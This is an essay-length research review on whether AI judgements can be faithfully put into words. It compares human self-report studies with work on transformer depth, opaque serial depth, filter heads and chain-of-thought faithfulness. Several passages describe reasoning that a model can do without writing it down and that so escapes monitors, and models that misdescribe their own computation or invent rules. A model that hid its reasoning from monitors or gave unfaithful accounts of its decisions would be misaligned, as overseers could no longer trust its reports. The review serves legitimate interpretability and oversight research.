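### What "cannot be put into sentences" can mean

Someone who says that a judgement cannot be put into sentences may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that no description is possible, that any accurate description is too long to read, or that whoever made the judgement doesn't know how they made it.

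It is possible in principle to describe a language model's computation completely in words, because a forward pass consists of many simple calculations and a sentence can describe each one. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs roughly 200 billion calculations for every token. At one sentence a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to read the account of a single token, so the account would be accurate but useless. The regime view therefore has to be a claim about *readable* explanations, as its definition says.

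Yudkowsky described a system whose plans he thought nobody could translate. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent that predicts by combining a vast range of possible programs. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he argued that these programs could represent the world in any way at all, so AIXI's users would have no idea what the representations referred to. But nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky did not extend the claim to all AI. He hoped to keep parts of his own design understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the "total headache".

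Whether a readable account exists depends on how the considerations combine. Suppose a judgement uses 20 criteria:

- If it is a weighted sum, 20 weights describe it.
- If the importance of each criterion also depends on each of the others, there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to describe as well.
- If every combination of criteria can matter in its own way, there are 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million.

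A reader could follow a one-paragraph explanation of the weighted sum or a few pages on the pairs, but not an explanation of the million combinations. A gradual increase in complexity can therefore end in a judgement that has no readable explanation. The regime view would be correct for such a judgement, provided that no simpler rule came close enough. It is an open question whether language models make many judgements like this, since a model given 20 criteria could rely almost entirely on two of them.

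If a decider doesn't know how it reached a judgement, that is much weaker evidence for the regime view, because someone else may be able to explain it. Claude misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but researchers described the two paths they had found in only a couple of sentences. Clancey likewise gave a readable account of strategies that MYCIN followed but could not print.

AlphaGo's feel for a position may be partly like this. Kulveit argues that nobody can easily trace a rating back to the games behind it. But a faithful explanation only has to identify what in the position produced the rating, and researchers can test that by moving a stone. Sarkar would find this unsatisfying, because he compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water and ignoring the valley. His objection is fair if we want to know why the model has its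 habits, but we can still ask which habits produced a particular answer.

### What to look for in the evidence

The dispute is about how long the shortest faithful explanation becomes as a judgement involves more considerations, and whether it stays short enough to read. Explanations could get worse on harder tasks under either view, so it is more useful to test whether longer explanations, better training or smaller steps reverse the decline.

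Comparisons between models of different sizes are hard to interpret, because a larger model may have a more complicated process to describe and also be better at describing it. Varying the number of criteria is more informative if researchers can tell a gradual decline in faithfulness from a sudden one. The table applies to complex judgements such as policy choices, since supporters of both views accept that some simple tasks have faithful explanations.

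| What changes | If the scale view is right | If the regime view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Short explanations may omit more, but longer or better ones make up for it | Explanations become more convincing without becoming much more faithful |
| Number of criteria | Faithfulness declines gradually, and extra length helps | Faithfulness drops sharply once the model relies on an overall impression, and extra length doesn't help |
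| Training | Training a model to report its reasons accurately also helps on new, complex judgements | Training helps on simple judgements, but on complex ones it yields better-sounding reasons or changes how the model decides |
| Decomposition | Enough small, readable steps give answers as good as the original judgement | The answers get worse, or at least one step still contains an unexplained judgement |

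## How well do people explain judgements that weigh many factors?

People also weigh many considerations at once, and since the 1960s psychologists have been checking how accurately people explain the judgements that result. If people can accurately report how they made these judgements, a judgement can be put into words even when it weighs many factors.

### Inferring weights from choices

Psychologists estimate a person's criterion weights from their choices, because the weights can't be observed directly. They ask the person to choose between two options many times, with different options each time. Suppose a person is choosing a home to rent, and one home is 2 points better for size but 4 points worse for quiet. If the person picks the larger home in about half of such cases, then 2 points of size are worth about 4 points of quiet to them, so size has about twice the weight.

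With more attributes, researchers use *regression*, a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict the choices. A common version for a choice between options A and B is:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−S), where S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d₁ is A's rating on the first attribute minus B's, and w₁ is that attribute's inferred weight. With weights of 0.6 for size and 0.3 for quiet, S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0 for the two homes, so the probability is one half.

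This works only if the attributes vary separately. If every large home in the experiment is also expensive, researchers can't tell whether someone who avoids those homes dislikes the size or the price. Researchers often invent the options to avoid this problem.

Afterwards, the person states how much each attribute counted, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the stated and inferred weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores scale, so a person whose stated weights were all double the inferred ones would still get 1.

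### Two stockbrokers

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two young stockbrokers. Broker A chose 11 factors, including dividend yield and the company's prospects for the coming year, as the fewest he could comfortably use to recommend a stock. Each factor had two values, such as high or low, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible companies. Slovic selected a balanced set of 128, and each broker spent about ten hours rating them from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy).

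Because the set was balanced, Slovic could measure a factor's effect by comparing the average ratings at its two values. Broker A gave an average of 4.53 to companies with poor prospects and 6.70 to those with good ones, a difference of 2.17. Only six of his 11 factors had a detectable effect on their own, although he had given an elaborate reason for including each one. Four of the others mattered only in combination with another factor.

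Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they chose stocks in similar ways, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. The trend in yearly earnings affected Broker B's ratings more than any other factor, but by itself it had almost no effect on Broker A's.

Slovic then asked each broker to divide 100 points among the factors according to their importance. Broker A's stated weights were very close to the inferred ones, and Broker B's were less accurate. But on a second measure of importance, which squares the effects and so exaggerates the largest, both brokers' stated weights were far off. Slovic suggested that the first measure was better if we expect experts to have some insight into their own judgements, but that argument is circular if we want to find out whether they have it.

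The brokers also interpreted some factors in light of others. For example, a high dividend raised Broker A's rating of a company when its profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. For each broker, Slovic detected such an effect in five of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 factors. Chance alone could produce two or three, but two of the pairs were the same for both brokers and had almost the same effect.

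A dozen effects accounted for about 79% of the variation in Broker A's ratings and 85% in Broker B's, even though judgements of this kind could in principle have depended on thousands of combinations. This favours the scale view, but a formula that predicts a rating may not describe how the broker reached it.

Slovic showed Broker A a graph of the pattern with dividends and margins and asked him to explain it. The broker replied that a good company with rising margins usually keeps its money for growth, so a high dividend suggests a less promising future. This reason is sensible, but he gave it after seeing the pattern, so he may have been working out why a broker would judge that way instead of remembering why he had.

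### Do people just give plausible reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people asked to explain a judgement usually pick a cause that seems plausible instead of recalling how they reached it. Their explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In one of their main examples, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

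Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed. She then reported how each detail had affected each rating. To find the real effects, the researchers compared the average ratings of readers who had a detail with those of readers who did not. They also asked a group of observers, who never saw the file, how such details would affect their own ratings. The correlations were:

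| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know that academic credentials should count, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were nearly useless and resembled the observers' guesses.

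Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows that people are aware of how they judge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Slovic's study did not include this comparison. Stockbrokers learn which factors ought to matter, so Broker A might have stated the same weights before rating any companies.

The experiment had weaknesses. Each correlation covers only five details and uses group averages, which could hide a reader who knew she had reacted unusually. Critics who reanalysed the results with other statistical tests found evidence that the readers did know something about their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that, in their own small experiments, they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong.

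The best known of those experiments involved four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The denials were probably wrong, but a shopper who said that the stockings seemed well knitted may still have been reporting a real impression. Position could have affected the choice through that impression, in which case the explanation would be incomplete but the stated reason would have played a part.

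### What people attend to, they can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report information reliably if they paid attention to it at the time and someone asks soon enough. Attended information enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 may have 315 in mind along the way and can report it. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer and has no steps to report. With practice, more steps become automatic and drop out of people's reports, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

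Ericsson and Simon thought many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson relied on had asked the wrong questions. People could often answer from general knowledge, without searching their memories, and sometimes had to answer long after the event. Some questions asked for information that no memory could contain, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another group. The readers of the job application had a similar problem, since each saw only one version of the file and had nothing to compare it with.

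When people had a rule in mind, their reports fitted their behaviour much better. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which, on all but 2 of 1,962 trials, the reasons people gave matched where they had put the card. But these rules were simple, unlike a judgement that balances a dozen factors.

Ericsson and Simon accepted that people's reports of their own thinking are often incomplete, and they trusted what a report contains more than conclusions drawn from what it leaves out. In their model, thinking aloud may slow people down slightly, but asking them for reasons can change how they think, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

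If Ericsson and Simon are right, how well people can explain a judgement depends on how they weighed the factors. Nobody could hold nine attributes of two homes in short-term memory at once, but someone who considers them one at a time might remember the important steps.

### Discarding options one attribute at a time

The best-known model of how people filter options comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In the process that Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, described, a person picks one desirable feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. Chance plays a part, because the probability of picking a feature next is proportional to its weight:

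probability of picking a feature = its weight ÷ total weight of the features that still separate the options

Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, describe a simpler version without the chance element. A person looking for a flat starts with the most important attribute and might rule out any flat with a commute of more than 30 minutes, then any that costs more than $1,500 a month, then any with fewer than two bedrooms. Each cut-off is a screening rule, so a 31-minute commute is enough to rule out a flat. Once only a few flats are left, the person may switch to weighing them against each other.

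A city could choose among the six traffic policies in the same way:

1. Require at least 5 for public support, which removes the congestion charge and parking fees.
2. Require at least 5 for affordability, which removes the metro line and road widening.
3. Require at least 5 for traffic reduction, which removes the cycle network and leaves bus lanes.

This process is easy to explain because it has only three steps, and a person could attend to each in turn. But a faithful explanation has to give the steps in the right order. If the city had started by requiring a fairness score of at least 5, bus lanes would still have won, but the city would have rejected the congestion charge as unfair rather than unpopular.

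Elimination can also mislead researchers who infer weights by regression. They could fit a weighted sum to the choices of someone who used cut-offs, but the weights would not describe how that person chose. An accurate explanation, such as "I ruled out anything unpopular", could then appear to be wrong.

### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to avoid this problem. They point out that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, which probably distorted the results. They estimated that only 40% of people in their own experiments used one.

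The researchers recruited about 300 people for each of three experiments. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, using a table that listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it later. In the film experiment, people also had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked.

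The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the others simplified it with one or more shortcuts:

- *Single attribute*: choose on one attribute and ignore the rest. With only two options, Morris and colleagues treat this as equivalent to elimination by aspects.
- *Equal weights*: decide which attributes count, then count them all equally.
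- *Better or worse*: note which option is better on each attribute, but ignore by how much.

These combine into six possible choice rules. For each person, the researchers estimated the best-fitting weights and the probability of each rule. They tested the procedure on simulated people whose weights and rules they knew, and it recovered both.

People then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. The researchers ran the home experiment twice, first with the same choices for everyone and then with new choices for each person:

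| | Homes, same choices | Homes, new choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole choice rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. But people who used several attributes were also accurate.

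People knew less about their choice rules. They gave fully correct reports two or three times as often as the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, but more than half still got at least one shortcut wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be the researchers' mistakes, since different rules can lead to similar choices and the models give only probabilities. The gap still matters because people can report their weights accurately without revealing a cut-off, as could happen in the traffic example.

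Morris and colleagues also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, by having observers describe another person's weights and rule. The observers saw all of that person's choices and earned more money for accurate descriptions. Their average correlation was still lower than that of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were less likely to identify the whole rule.

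People therefore knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out from watching. This may have been a memory of the process or general self-knowledge, such as "I hate small homes". Morris and colleagues think self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they accept that they have not ruled it out. Their reason is that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

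The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiment to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions for the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. However, the specialists were right about the choice rules, for which their predictions averaged 36%.

### Does weighing many factors rule out a faithful report?

These experiments are evidence that weighing many factors does not by itself prevent people from reporting a judgement. People who used several of the nine attributes described their weights fairly accurately. They were less reliable about the rule, though it could be described in a sentence or two.

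The regime view could still be right despite these results, because it covers only some judgements and the experiments made reporting unusually easy. The researchers had already named the attributes and put them in a table, whereas a planner has to notice what matters and may react to something that has no name. Participants also chose between only two options each time, so they didn't have to narrow down a long list.

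The models that Morris and colleagues used also do not allow one attribute to change the importance of another. Their checks suggested that this made little difference for homes and films. But supporters of the regime view have in mind judgements that depend on the whole combination of factors, and these experiments were not designed to measure that dependence. Slovic did find some combined effects by analysing 128 ratings, and each could be described in a sentence. But the study did not test whether Broker A could have reported them without seeing the graphs.

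### People as a baseline for AI

The human correlations, from 0.57 to 0.86, are a rough standard for language models that make similar choices and then state how much weight they gave each factor, as in later experiments. This standard does not extend to policy advice, because nobody has measured how accurately people report their weights when they choose a housing policy from hundreds of options.

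A model could match the human figures without having the same kind of self-knowledge. Ericsson and Simon attribute accurate reports to what people hold in short-term memory, and a model may have no equivalent. It has also learned from a huge amount of human writing about what ought to matter in a home or a policy, so, like the observers who never saw the job application, it could give accurate weights whenever the conventional answer happened to be right. Researchers can check for this by asking a different model to guess the first model's weights from the same choices. If the guesses are just as accurate as the first model's report, the report is not evidence of special access to how it chose.

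Researchers can test a model more strictly than a person in one respect. Someone who has already chosen between two homes will remember them, and that memory can affect their answer when asked again with one detail changed. Researchers can run a model again with no record of its earlier choice, change only the size of one home, and repeat this thousands of times.

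## Which reasoning can a language model do without writing it down?

People can report what they held in short-term memory. A language model's closest equivalent is the text it has written so far, which a reader can see in full. How much of a judgement the reader can see therefore depends on which parts the model must write down and which it can finish inside a forward pass. Whether the model must write something down depends less on how much work the task involves than on how much of that work has to happen in order.

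### Deep tasks and wide tasks

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers for every token, using what the previous layer produced for that token and the ones before it. Layer 11 can therefore use a result from layer 10, but layer 9 can't. A standard transformer can pass that result back to earlier layers only by writing it as a token and running again.

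Suppose a model has to plan how to rebuild a tower of blocks on a crowded table. Whether the 30th move is possible depends on where the first 29 left the blocks, just as the block-moving program SHRDLU had to move a pyramid before it could move the cube underneath. A task is *deep* when its steps depend on earlier ones in this way. If it needs more steps in a row than the model's layers can carry out, the model has to write some of them down.

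Weighing the six traffic policies on five criteria is *wide* instead. If each operation can combine only two numbers, the work goes like this:

1. Multiply each of the 30 ratings by its weight. No multiplication has to wait for another, so this takes one round.
2. Add up the five products for each policy, in pairs. This takes three rounds.
3. Compare the six scores, in pairs, to find the highest. This takes three more.

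That is 59 operations in seven rounds. With 600 policies and 50 criteria, it would take 59,999 operations, about a thousand times as many, but only 17 rounds. A plan of 59 moves, each depending on the one before, would take 59 rounds.

Extra options and criteria can therefore add a lot of work to a policy choice without making it much deeper, and a model may not need to write that work down. Like any weighted sum, the choice would still be easy to put into words.

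Simple cut-offs are also wide. The city in the earlier example applied three cut-offs one after another, but a network could check all 18 ratings at once and still end up with bus lanes. Road widening would fail on both affordability and traffic. If the model then wrote that it had ruled out road widening on cost before considering traffic, its explanation would be plausible but would describe a sequence that never happened.

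### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if a network stores its numbers with limited precision, a forward pass can compute only what a certain kind of shallow circuit can. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit can get wider as the input gets longer, but its depth stays the same. Such circuits are good at counting, adding and comparing, which is most of what a weighted sum requires.

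Language models are bad at long chains of reasoning that they don't write down. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a single pass can't always solve planning problems or work out what follows from a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN's rules were roughly of this kind, apart from their certainty factors. Several of these results depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The results also apply only when the input is long enough, so a model may still solve small cases in one pass.

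Writing out the steps removes much of the limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps, the model gains little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a slightly modified transformer can keep track of a changing situation over a sequence of any length.

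An experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between wide and deep tasks. The researchers trained small transformers on two tasks with 60 possible answers each. One was to add numbers on a clock with 60 positions, where order makes no difference. The other was to combine rotations of a solid object with 60 possible orientations, where order matters. With 128 items and no written steps, four-layer models could still do the addition but did no better than chance on the rotations. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got the rotations right at every length the researchers tried.

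He and colleagues also measured how many rotations a model could follow in one pass, and found about 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. One likely reason these numbers far exceed the number of layers is that rotations can be grouped. A network can combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, so each round halves the number left. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that doubling the length of such a sequence requires only a fixed number of extra layers. A task that looks like a long chain of steps can therefore need fairly few layers. Planning is harder because the model has to choose the moves as well as follow them, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for planning in general.

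The theory gives a limit on what a model could do, and real models often fall well short of it. He and colleagues also described the rotation task in words to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without writing out their reasoning, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. They did just as badly on the addition task, which a much smaller network had learned to do without written reasoning. This may be because the prompt presented the addition as a series of table lookups, so the models would first have had to identify it as addition.

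### Measuring how much a model can do unread

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts numbers on this limit. It defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. The count works in nearly the same way as the count of seven rounds above, with operations that take at most two inputs. If readers can understand each token, the count restarts whenever the model writes one.

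The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, has a calculated depth of at most 11,662, and the smallest, with 1 billion, at most 4,490. Both figures are far larger than seven rounds, but most of a network's depth goes on arithmetic, such as adding up thousands of numbers in every layer. A depth of 11,662 therefore does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning.

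Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the layers adds 6,880, while doubling the numbers per token adds only 320 and doubling the length of the text adds 80. Larger models can therefore make many more comparisons in parallel without becoming much better able to reason silently in long chains. Sheffield and colleagues found that this depth had grown slowly in open models and that none of those that reason in text exceeded 17,000.

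Other designs could quickly increase opaque depth. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A hundred such steps would make the opaque depth a hundred times greater. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much less useful for monitoring than that of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason, though they say the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

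The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over as many as 48 steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and roughly 48 times if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model originally learned to produce it from human writing or similar material, even if later training has made it hard to follow. They use this definition because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training starts. A low depth therefore shows that a long chain of reasoning must pass through the text, but not that anyone could follow it.

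### How a model picks an item from a list

The depth argument suggests that a model could filter options without writing out its reasoning. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) shows how one model does this. The researchers gave Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers, a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and told it to find the fruit.

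A transformer moves information between tokens with parts called *attention heads*. Each head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* for each token it can draw on. It takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. At the end of the fruit prompt, some heads in the middle layers concentrated on "Peach". To find out whether these heads were responsible for the answer, the researchers moved their queries from one prompt to another:

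1. They ran the fruit prompt and saved the queries at the end.
2. They took a prompt with a different list, which told the model to find a vehicle.
3. They ran the second prompt with the saved queries in place of its own.

The model now favoured the fruit in the second list in 86% of 512 tests. Moving a single head's query often didn't change the answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore used an automatic search to find a small set of heads that worked together. For this task, the set had 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Stopping these heads from reading the list cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to 79 random heads lowered it only to 99.6%.

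The queries seem to hold the condition "is a fruit" rather than the answer "Peach". They still worked in 80% of tests when the first list had no fruit, and they also worked when the second list was in another language. In 65% of tests, adding the query for fruit to the query for vehicle made the model look for an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle.

These results held when the question came after the list. When it came first, moving the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read it and storing a kind of flag on the ones that matched. To test this, they took the internal numbers for an item from a prompt where it was the right answer and put them into a prompt where it was wrong. They also replaced the numbers for the other items, so that only this one carried a flag. The model then tended to choose the flagged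 item, regardless of what the question asked for. Adding a flag made little difference when the question came after the list.

A model can therefore reach the same answer to the same question about the same list by two different routes. The explanation "I checked each item as I read it" would be roughly faithful for one route and wrong for the other, and nobody could tell from the answer which route the model took. Both routes are easy to describe, like the two paths in Claude's addition, but researchers got the descriptions by altering the network's internals, not by asking the model to explain itself.

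These tasks are also much simpler than choosing a policy, because the lists were short, each had a single condition, and nothing had to be weighed. Even counting the matching items seemed to use other parts of the network, since the model still got 90% right after the researchers disabled the heads they had found for that task. A forward pass should be deep enough to compute a weighted sum, but the study doesn't show that Llama-70B computes one.

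### Asking models to explain what they did silently

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks in a single forward pass, with no written reasoning. The researchers then asked each model to justify its answers and, except in chess, to state the rules of the task in a separate conversation. Another language model, which had the correct rules, judged the replies.

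| Task | What the model learned to do | What happened when it had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Put four to eight numbers in increasing order | It could usually state the rule, but sometimes said the order was alphabetical |
| Two-step lookup | Look up two symbols in one table, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and find the colour for the result in a second table | It generally gave wrong reasons |
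| Grid game | Move a piece on a 4 × 4 board, where a player can capture only from certain squares | Its play improved but its explanations did not, and it made up rules |
| Chess | Give the first move of the solution to a puzzle | Llama's reasons were partly readable and wrong, and gpt-oss-20b's became harder to follow as training went on |

The success with sorting is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The model had the sorted list in its context when it justified its answer, and increasing order is the first rule most people would guess. The researchers noticed a similar problem in a version of the lookup task with addition instead of subtraction. The model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed the rule about as often before any training.

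The lookup task is the most informative of the four because it involves subtraction. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and both tables changed every time, so the model almost certainly had to subtract one number from the other. An explanation that leaves out the difference is missing a step that took place. In chess, nobody knows what the network computed. It may have been an overall impression like AlphaGo's, with no short reason to report. Even so, an explanation that misstates the rules or the position can't be faithful.

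The researchers also trained both models on the grid game with written reasoning, expecting this to produce clear explanations. Both learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent, and neither could state the rules afterwards. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules even as it learned to choose good moves. Training had rewarded only the moves, so the text a model writes while reasoning may not describe what it is doing.

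These results may make models look worse at explaining themselves than they are. The training was very narrow, and a model that had learned to sort lists could do noticeably worse when it had to insert one new number. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to discuss chess, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked self-knowledge or had lost ordinary language. Much larger models might do better, especially on tasks they did not learn by producing thousands of bare answers.

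### When filtering becomes deep

Some filtering needs many steps in a row. Suppose a city removes the weakest policy, recalculates the weights according to how the remaining policies differ, and repeats this until one is left. Each round depends on which policies the previous round left. Six policies take only five rounds, but 600 take 599, and a model would probably have to write many of those down. Nested rules can also require sequential steps. For example, a cut-off might apply only if the policy needs a grant, which in turn depends on the outcome of another rule.

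Looking up facts in sequence also adds depth. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that models can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" when they first write down that the performer is John Lennon, but often fail when they have to answer immediately. The filter-heads study found a milder version of this problem. Moving a query worked in 84% of tests when the condition was a person's profession, but in only 50% when it was nationality. The nationality figure rose to 63% when the prompt first told the model to recall where each person was from.

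This limit has changed with newer models. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, has reported that recent models can do some chains of two or three lookups without writing anything, and that repeating the question helps. Repetition lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no layers, so it isn't obvious why it would help with a chain. One suggestion is that the model makes many unreliable attempts at once and uses the most common result.

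Writing out its reasoning may also help a model when it could answer without doing so. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat a question as a choice among N possible answers. They estimate that the error from answering directly grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. Splitting the question into n smaller choices, each among m options, gives an error of at most about n × m^(2/d) on the same scale.

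If d = 4, the power is one half. Choosing directly from 625 policies then gives an error of √625 = 25, while making four successive choices among five options gives 4 × √5, or about 9. With six policies, choosing directly gives √6, or about 2.4, while choosing between two groups and then among three policies gives √2 + √3, or about 3.1. By this estimate, a model does better if it narrows down a long list in writing, but may do worse if it reasons at length about a short one. The estimate assumes that every question has one correct answer, which may not be true of a policy choice.

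A model can also do the same work both silently and in writing. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) found that models worked out the answers to simple subproblems while reading a question, but did not reuse those results when they reasoned in writing.

A real recommendation is likely to involve both deep and wide work. A model advising the city might look up whether a metro line qualifies for a national grant, use the answer to work out the cost to the city, and then rate the line's affordability. It would have good reason to write down these steps, which a reader could check. Once it had all 30 ratings, it could apply the cut-off and compare the policies in one pass, then write that bus lanes offer the best balance. The text would be long and mostly accurate but could still omit the rule that eliminated the congestion charge.

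## Is written reasoning more faithful on harder tasks?

A model has to use its chain of thought only when it can't finish a task in one forward pass. The written reasoning should therefore matter more on harder tasks, and several experiments suggest that it does. But when researchers planted hints in exam questions, models were less likely on hard questions than on easier ones to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

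These findings can both be true because they concern different properties of an explanation. Researchers damage a chain of thought to test whether the answer depends on it, and they plant hints to test whether it mentions every important influence on the answer. A harder task can make the answer depend more on the written reasoning while making that reasoning less complete.

### Damaging the text

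*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model before it answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. In another, they used a separate model to put a mistake into one sentence, then had the original model continue from there.

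In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The figure in the question was still 24%, so the model seems to have relied on its reasoning instead of checking the question again.

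The model's reliance on its written reasoning varied a lot between tests. The chain of thought changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without a chain of thought, the model got 28% of the algebra problems right and between 82% and 96% of the science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that it relied on its reasoning for algebra because it could not do the problems otherwise.

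One set of logic questions fits this explanation less well. Written reasoning raised the model's accuracy on them only from 42% to 43%, yet its answers depended on that reasoning more than they did in any other test except algebra. A model can therefore depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

How hard a task is also depends on the model. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. The researchers then gave models of several sizes sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models relied less on their reasoning, and models of every size relied on it more for harder sums. Adding 16 numbers is a wide task that a network could in principle do in a few rounds, but these models still used the written steps. A model weighing many criteria might use written steps too, even if it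 could manage without them.

### Forcing a model to continue from a mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. In the earlier experiments, the model gave its final answer in a new turn of the conversation, which may have let it work the answer out again from the question. Jia and Mu had it carry straight on from the mistake:

1. Take a question that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps.
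2. Change one step and delete everything after it.
3. Make the model continue from the changed step.
4. Check whether its final answer is now wrong.

For example, a step might be "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The researchers change 3 to 7 and the total to 12. The model may carry on as if the total were 8, point out the mistake and correct it, or use 12 and get the wrong answer. Jia and Mu call the last of these *error propagation*.

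Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google. They used three collections of questions: GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from psychology to law, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult puzzles in logic, counting and language. Across 21,238 continuations, the results were:

| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy | Mistakes that led to a wrong answer |
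|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

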